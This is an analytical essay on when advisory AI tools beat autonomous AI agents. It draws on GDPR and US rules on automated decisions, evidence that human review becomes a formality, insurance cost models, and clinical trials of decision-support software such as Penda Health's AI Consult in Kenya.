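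Article 22 looks more favorable to advisory tools, because a company can avoid the rule by having a person make the decision. But that person may need to do more than pass on a computer's answer. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores to banks. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and that the bank decided on the loan. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. A company that sells only advice can therefore fall under Article 22 if its customers rely heavily on that advice.

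American insurance laws restrict denials but not approvals, so agents can still approve claims by themselves. Suppose the insurer in the worked example, with errors costing $300, denied one claim in five and had to pay a clerk to fully review each denial. The review would add $18 per denied claim, or $3.60 averaged over all claims. The agent would then cost $20.60 per claim, still well below the $30 for a clerk who always uses advice. The insurer would let the agent approve claims and pay people to decide the rest, which would also protect the customers with the most to lose.

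Illinois's law on AI in therapy, on the other hand, restricts advice itself. Therapists there can use AI to schedule appointments and, with limits, to keep records. But a chatbot can't offer clients therapy, even though it only talks to them and they decide what to do. Lawmakers were worried about what bad advice could do to a vulnerable person with no professional involved. So a rule that requires a human professional can keep advisory products, as well as agents, out of a market.

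Federal purchasing rules do not favor autonomous agents or advisory tools, and an agency could comply with them while buying only one kind. The White House's budget office calls AI "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects people's rights or safety. This includes advisory tools whose recommendations officials usually follow. Agencies had until April 2026 to meet the requirements for high-impact AI or stop using it, unless they granted a waiver. A companion memorandum, which governs new AI contracts from October 2025, encourages agencies to pay for performance and avoid depending on one vendor. In December 2025 the office added requirements that language models be truthful and ideologically neutral.

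### When human review is a formality

These rules help advisory tools only if the reviewer examines each case carefully. In the example with $300 errors, a clerk who reviewed every claim as thoroughly as if settling it alone would raise the cost of supervision from $2 to $20 and the agent's total cost from $17 to $35. Advice costs almost the same ($35.28) when clerks use it 34% of the time.

That calculation assumes the clerk catches none of the agent's mistakes. If thorough review cut the error rate from 5% to 3%, the total would be $29, about the same as for a clerk who always uses advice. The totals are close because the two arrangements are then nearly identical, with a machine proposing an answer and a person studying the case before anything happens.

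A quick review costs almost nothing. In 2023 the news organization ProPublica reported that the American health insurer Cigna used software to flag claims for rejection when the treatment did not match an approved diagnosis. Company doctors then signed off on the rejections in batches. Over two months in 2022 they rejected more than 300,000 claims, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report and said the system sped up payment for routine procedures. If $20 buys half an hour of a clerk's time, 1.2 seconds costs about one cent, so such a signature would raise the agent's cost from $17 to $17.01.

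Courts can sometimes recognize when human review is only a formality. In April 2023 an appeals court in Amsterdam ruled on a case brought by drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged them for fraud. Uber said its staff had made the decisions, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic, so Article 22 of the GDPR applied. But the drivers had to sue to establish this, and few people who lose an account or a benefit will do so.

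Human reviews are also hard to judge from the outside. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centers used software that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the help they could get. Clerks could change the result but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. Nobody can tell from that rate alone whether the clerks had stopped thinking or the software was usually right.

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. Green argues that such policies can make matters worse by giving agencies an excuse to adopt unreliable software and leaving frontline staff to take the blame. The experiments with doctors and hiring managers support Green's doubts about how well people can oversee a machine.

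Still, there are reasons besides accuracy to require a person. Someone whose insurer has refused to cover treatment may need to explain a fact that is missing from the file, and a human reviewer can ask about it. This is a good argument for human appeals, but a weaker one for having a person approve every routine decision, since the approver usually sees the same file the machine used.

A regulator could test whether human review is more than a formality by slipping cases with known errors into a reviewer's normal work and counting how many the reviewer catches, as airport security agencies do with fake weapons. The test would also need to include cases where the machine is right, or a reviewer could pass by rejecting everything. If a reviewer misses most of the planted errors, the company could reduce the reviewer's workload, improve the explanations or stop claiming that a person makes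 the decision.

### Paying for fewer mistakes

Public buyers could create demand for useful advice by paying firms to use it. In the insurance example, the insurer pays only $300 on average for a mistake that costs a customer $3,000, so it prefers the agent at $17 per claim to a clerk who always uses advice at $30. A public fee of just over $13 for each claim the clerk handles would change that choice. The error rate would then fall from 5% to 3%, saving customers an average of $60 per claim.

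If the government instead pays for installation and the clerks use the tool only 34% of the time, the fee would have to exceed $18.28 to change the insurer's choice. The error rate would fall only from 5% to 4.98%, and customers would save 60 cents. Medicare made a similar mistake when it paid for the use of mammography software and got no measurable improvement.

The buyer should compare the errors of staff alone, staff with advice and the agent alone, and pay the adviser's vendor for the reduction in errors, minus the cost of the staff's time. Paying each time someone opens the tool wouldn't solve the problem, because clerks could open it and ignore the answer. The contract should also end payment if the benefit disappears. Medicare paid separately for mammography software until 2017, although *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* cites a study of mammograms from 1998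 to 2002 that had already linked the software to less accurate readings.

A large buyer can measure error rates well. To have an 80% chance of telling a 5% error rate from a 3% one, the insurer would need to check about 1,500 claims handled each way. A national insurer could do this in a few days, but a small clinic might never see enough patients. Rare harms need far larger samples. The buyer would also need to find out the right answer for each case, which can take months or years in medicine. Small buyers would do better to share results or rely on tests run by a public agency.

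Contracts that pay for results may also reward a convenient result instead of the right one. In January 2026 Medicare began a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which technology companies use AI to help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Only a clinician can decide to refuse approval, but the companies earn a share of the money Medicare saves, so a company can earn more when its clinicians agree with the software's doubts about a treatment. Medicare audits the companies and can penalize them for wrong refusals, so the pilot may work well. But a contract for advice should count good treatments refused as well as bad treatments avoided. Otherwise, the vendor has a reason to give wrong advice when it is profitable.

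## Whether better design can make people use advice

In the insurance example with $3,000 errors, advice would become cheaper than the agent if better design raised uptake from 34%, the average for hospital systems, to about 54%.

### What successful systems had in common

*Improving clinical practice using clinical decision support systems* (Kawamoto, Houlihan and Balas, 2005) examined 70 randomized trials to find out why only some systems changed what clinicians did. The clearest difference was whether the advice arrived automatically during the clinician's normal work. Three quarters of the automatic systems succeeded, but none of the systems that clinicians had to consult on their own initiative did.

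Clinicians also responded more to a recommendation, such as starting a particular heart drug, than to a statement that the patient was at high risk. Of the 32 computer systems that gave a recommendation automatically, at the time and place of the decision, 30 succeeded. Kawamoto and colleagues concluded that a system should minimize the effort of getting advice and acting on it. Stronger wording and citations to medical research made little difference, so persuasion seemed to matter less.

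Eight years later, *Features of effective computerised clinical decision support systems* (Roshanov, Fernandes and colleagues, 2013) repeated the analysis with 162 trials and got different results. Automatic advice was no more likely to succeed than other advice. Advice inside an electronic record or ordering system did worse than advice delivered in other ways, by enough to lower a 58% chance of success to about 34%. The systems most likely to succeed made clinicians give a reason before overriding the advice.

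Roshanov and colleagues also criticized Kawamoto's team for testing 15 features on a set of trials with only 23 failures, when a reliable test would have needed about 460 trials. But both analyses share a weakness, because they compare different systems. A system that delivers advice automatically may also have more capable developers or a more cooperative hospital.

Van de Velde, Heselmans and colleagues (2018), in *A systematic review of trials evaluating success factors of interventions*, avoided much of this problem by collecting 66 trials that compared decision support with and without a particular feature. (Roshanov was one of the co-authors.)

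| Feature | Cost it removes | Kawamoto and colleagues, share of systems that succeeded | Roshanov and colleagues, odds of success | Van de Velde and colleagues, recommended care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice arrives automatically | Searching for it | +75 points | No clear effect | +22.2 points |
| Advice appears in the record or ordering system | Opening another program | +37 points | Multiplied by 0.37 | – |
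| A recommendation, not only an assessment | Interpreting the result | +35 points | – | −0.4 points |
| Advice uses more details about the patient | Reading irrelevant advice | – | – | +6.2 points |
| User must respond or give a reason to refuse | None, since it makes refusing slower | +41 points | Multiplied by 11.2 | +0.1 points |

Automatic delivery has the best evidence behind it, but the 22-point gain comes from only three trials, and Van de Velde's team had low confidence in that estimate. Few hospitals should expect a gain that large, since it is almost four times the average gain from having decision support at all. In one trial that measured something closer to uptake, automatic delivery raised it by 11 points. Adding that to the average of 34% would give 45%, which is still too low for the insurer.

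People don't have to look for automatic advice, but it interrupts them, so it helps only if most of the interruptions are worthwhile. This may explain why advice inside electronic records did badly in the 2013 analysis, since each new warning there competes with all the others for attention.

Data entry involves a similar compromise. Advice is more useful when it accounts for more of the patient's circumstances, but someone may have to type them in, which took INTERNIST-1's users over an hour. Consistent with this, Kouri found that uptake was higher when developers had checked the patient data beforehand.

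### Orders that go ahead unless someone refuses

A default order takes effect unless the doctor changes it, so a doctor who agrees with the recommendation no longer has to do anything to carry it out.

Raban, Gates and colleagues (2023), in *Effectiveness of non-interruptive nudge interventions in electronic health records*, reviewed nine changes to hospital defaults, all of which affected what clinicians ordered. In one study, doctors ordered a follow-up platelet count after 7% of platelet transfusions. When the hospital ticked the box for them in advance, the share rose to 59.4%. It fell back to 7.5% when the hospital stopped doing so, which suggests that the default probably changed what doctors ordered without changing their views on platelet counts.

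In a review summarized by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, defaults were among the most effective ways to influence clinicians, while reminders had no significant effect. Defaults can also save work. *Effect of an Electronic Health Record “Nudge” on Opioid Prescribing* reports that a new default reduced the keystrokes doctors needed to write a prescription.

But defaults are just as powerful when the advice is wrong. An English hospital raised prescriptions of an antiseptic mouthwash from 55.3% to 90.4% by adding it automatically to admission orders. In 2022, American infection-control guidelines advised against using that antiseptic for patients on ventilators, because it might increase deaths.

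Randomized trials have also been less favorable than the hospital studies, most of which had no random assignment. *Effectiveness of clinician-directed default nudges*, a 2025 review of six randomized trials, found inconsistent effects on unnecessary tests and treatments. Smaller default opioid prescriptions may have reduced overprescribing in some cases, but increased it in one. A default of ten tablets could increase overprescribing if some doctors would otherwise have prescribed five.

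Doctors can accept a default recommendation without the hospital having enough staff to carry it out. *Default palliative care consultation for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (2024) reports a trial in which hospitals automatically ordered a visit from specialists in relieving symptoms for patients aged 65 or older with advanced lung disease, dementia or kidney failure. Doctors cancelled fewer than 10% of these orders, according to HealthDay's *'Default' Orders for Palliative Care Speed Relief for Hospital Patients in Pain*. Yet Penn LDI reports that only 43.9% of the patients received a consultation, compared with 16.6% under usual care. The hospitals had not hired more specialists, which probably explains most of the shortfall. The patients did not leave the hospital significantly sooner.

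In *Algorithm-based palliative care in patients with cancer*, Parikh tested using an algorithm to choose patients for palliative care consultations. This increased consultations and reduced cancer drug treatment near the end of life, but did not change patients' quality of life.

A pre-ticked box on a form that a doctor still has to sign is advice, at least in principle, but software whose orders go ahead unless a doctor cancels them is closer to an agent with a human veto. The American Medical Association's billing categories already class such software as autonomous. If defaults are the most reliable way to get people to follow advice, that is some evidence for Gwern's view that people prefer to have things done for them.

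### A language model that checks every visit

Language models can read a clinician's ordinary notes, so nobody has to re-enter the case in a special format. They can also comment on almost any condition. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, had already used simple programmed reminders, but these covered only some common conditions. Together with other improvements, the reminders raised adherence to national guidelines from 40% to over 90% within a year.

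In February 2024 Penda introduced AI Consult, which used an OpenAI model to comment on a visit when the clinician clicked a button. *A Mixed-Methods Evaluation of Clinician Experiences and Adoption Patterns* found that clinicians used it in 21.7% of 258,106 visits over eight months, although use rose from 4% to 47% in that period. According to the study, overconfidence will limit the use of a tool that people must ask for help, since a clinician who feels sure of a diagnosis sees no reason to click.

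Penda's second version, from January 2025, checks the notes in the background whenever the clinician finishes a section such as the diagnosis or the prescription. A green tick means that the model, GPT-4o, has no concerns. A yellow bell offers advice that the clinician can ignore. The clinician must acknowledge a red warning before continuing but can still leave everything unchanged.

Michigan Public (2026) reports that Njeri, a clinical officer, heard an unusual whoosh in an infant's chest. Clinical officers provide most primary care in Kenya and have three years of training plus an internship. Njeri credits the tool with helping her catch a possible heart defect, which a specialist later confirmed.

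Small design details mattered a lot. In early tests, the check ran when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to take back. Before the developers added the green tick, clinicians waited in case a warning was about to appear.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) studied the second version in nearly 40,000 visits at 15 clinics. Penda randomly gave about half of the clinicians access to it. Independent physicians rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

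| Type of error | Reduction in the first month | Reduction in the next seven weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 16.7% | 31.8% |
| Choosing tests | 13.8% | 10.3% |
| Diagnosis | 6.4% | 16.0% |
| Treatment | 4.3% | 12.7% |

In the first month, Penda trained the clinicians but did little to make sure they used the tool. The reductions in diagnosis and treatment errors that month could have been due to chance. Clinicians who saw the red warnings left them unresolved almost as often as clinicians whose warnings the software recorded but didn't show.

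Penda then had respected colleagues coach the others, and told each clinician how often they resolved warnings compared with everyone else. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the other group. Penda had also fixed a fault that made the warnings arrive late, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the coaching, but installing a well-designed tool had not been enough on its own.

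The later results are good for an advisory tool, but most of the errors remained. Korom and colleagues' figures imply that treatment errors fell from about 57% of visits to 49%. The physicians rated written notes, so part of the gain may reflect better record-keeping. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyze it.

### The randomized trial

A more independent test followed between April and July 2025. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without the tool's second version, and enrolled 9,691 patients. The trial added no incentives to use it.

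Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Failure included a return visit with the same symptoms, a missed diagnosis or an emergency admission. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the result favored the tool, but chance could explain it. The plausible range ran from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. The researchers had planned the trial to detect a halving of failures, which was a large effect to expect from any advice when 98% of patients did well without it.

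Reviewers again judged the diagnoses and treatment plans better with the tool. Older decision support also clearly changed what clinicians did but had little detectable effect on patients' health.

The model cost about four cents per patient. The median visit lasted 11 minutes whether or not the clinician had the tool, and patients whose clinicians had it spent about 15 cents less on antibiotics.

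An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of the red warnings and judged 92% of them at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed 19.5% of the warnings fully, 57.3% partly and 23.2% not at all. Uptake was well above the insurer's 54% if partly followed warnings count, but far below it if they don't. The panel thought the clinician's response was justified in only 28.4% of cases, so clinicians could still have accepted much more good advice.

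Other Kenyan clinicians have had similar difficulties. In *Feasibility, acceptance, and workflow integration of an AI-enabled clinical decision support system*, Kamau, Mbugua and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians welcomed a tool for chronic diseases, but that the main obstacle was fitting it into work that still relied partly on paper records.

### When advice is too easy to accept

Making advice easier to accept also makes bad advice easier to accept. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues (2026) reviewed 1,469 records from the button version of AI Consult. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits, even though nearly all the guidance matched local guidelines. But in 115 visits the tool made an actively harmful recommendation, and 67 of those recommendations appeared in the final notes.

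Penda's own earlier audit of 100 cases had found no harmful advice. The later review found some in 7.8% of visits, and at that rate the chance of finding none in 100 would be about 3 in 10,000. The two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards, so buyers have good reason not to rely on a vendor's own safety check.

The insurer could get perfect uptake by giving its clerks an "approve" button that they always press, but this would cost more than an equally accurate agent because the insurer would still be paying for the clerks' time. If the clerks pressed the button faster, the labor cost would fall, but the advisory tool would effectively become an agent. Many experienced users of Claude Code let it act as an agent by turning off approval altogether.

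Explaining an AI's advice does not always help people spot its mistakes. In 2021, Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested explanations on tasks such as judging whether a review was positive and answering questions from a law school admission test. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right, and did not make them more accurate overall.

Explanations work better when they are quick to check. In experiments that Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues published in 2023, people solved mazes with an AI's help. On hard mazes, they relied less on the AI's wrong answers when an explanation made its route easy to verify. Advice on professional decisions is rarely this easy to check. Checking a persuasive paragraph about a rash can take as much knowledge as diagnosing the rash, and the dermatologists in Chanda's study gave up correct answers when they thought a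 source supported the tool's mistake.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, had 199 people choose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI. Some had to answer first, some had to wait for the advice, and some had to ask for it. These groups followed wrong advice less often than people who were simply shown the advice with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced this overreliance. Those designs would be hard to sell to customers who choose the software they like best.

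Answering first can also make people reject good advice. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded an answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. Answering first would have helped the doctors in the Pakistani trial, who accepted too much bad advice, but it would probably have hurt the kidney specialists using GPT-5, who rejected too much good advice. A designer needs to know which mistake users are making before deciding whether to have them answer first.

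Making advice hard to refuse can be dangerous. Roshanov and colleagues describe a trial of a warning against combining the blood thinner warfarin with a certain antibiotic. To override the warning, doctors had to certify a particular diagnosis or call the pharmacist. They dropped 57% of the orders, compared with 13% when a pharmacist called them instead. But the trial's researchers stopped it because four patients waited too long for drugs they needed.

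AI Consult's colors are a sensible compromise because they interrupt clinicians only when the model flags a serious problem. They were also informative, since physicians found treatment errors in 68% of visits that ended with a red warning about treatment, 54% of those that ended in yellow and 34% of those that ended in green. But a clinician who stops checking for errors after seeing a green tick will miss the ones in that 34% of visits.

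### Where usability could be enough

The 54% threshold assumes that advice halves the clerk's errors whenever the clerk uses it, so the advice must prevent about 27% of all the clerk's errors to be cheaper than the agent. AI Consult reduced diagnosis errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13%. With a 13% reduction, the clerk would still get 5.2% of claims wrong, which is worse than the agent. Newer models should give better advice than GPT-4o, but they would also make better agents.

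Background checking makes the threshold easier to reach. Suppose a checker warns the clerk about 60% of the clerk's mistakes and 5% of correct decisions, and each warning costs $1 to read. The clerk would then see warnings on 8% of claims, so reading them would cost about eight cents per claim. Excluding the price of the checker, using the clerk would cost less than using the unchecked agent once the clerk corrected about 45% of the mistakes the checker finds. If the clerk corrected them all, the cost would fall to about $92 per claim. But the insurer could attach a similar checker to the agent and pay $86.80 per claim.

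When errors cost $300, usability can't close the gap, because the clerk's time alone costs more than the agent.

Advice competes better with autonomous agents when a person has to be there anyway. GPT-4o could not put a stethoscope on the infant's chest, so Penda would have paid for Njeri's time with or without the tool. The advice then only has to be worth its price and the time spent reading it. At four cents per patient and almost no extra minutes, it doesn't have to help much. Better design is most likely to make advice competitive in work like this, where someone must examine a patient, inspect a building or meet a client, mistakes are serious, and the person can check a warning quickly. An insurer that receives all its claims as electronic forms doesn't have this reason to keep a clerk on the routine ones, however good the clerk's software is.
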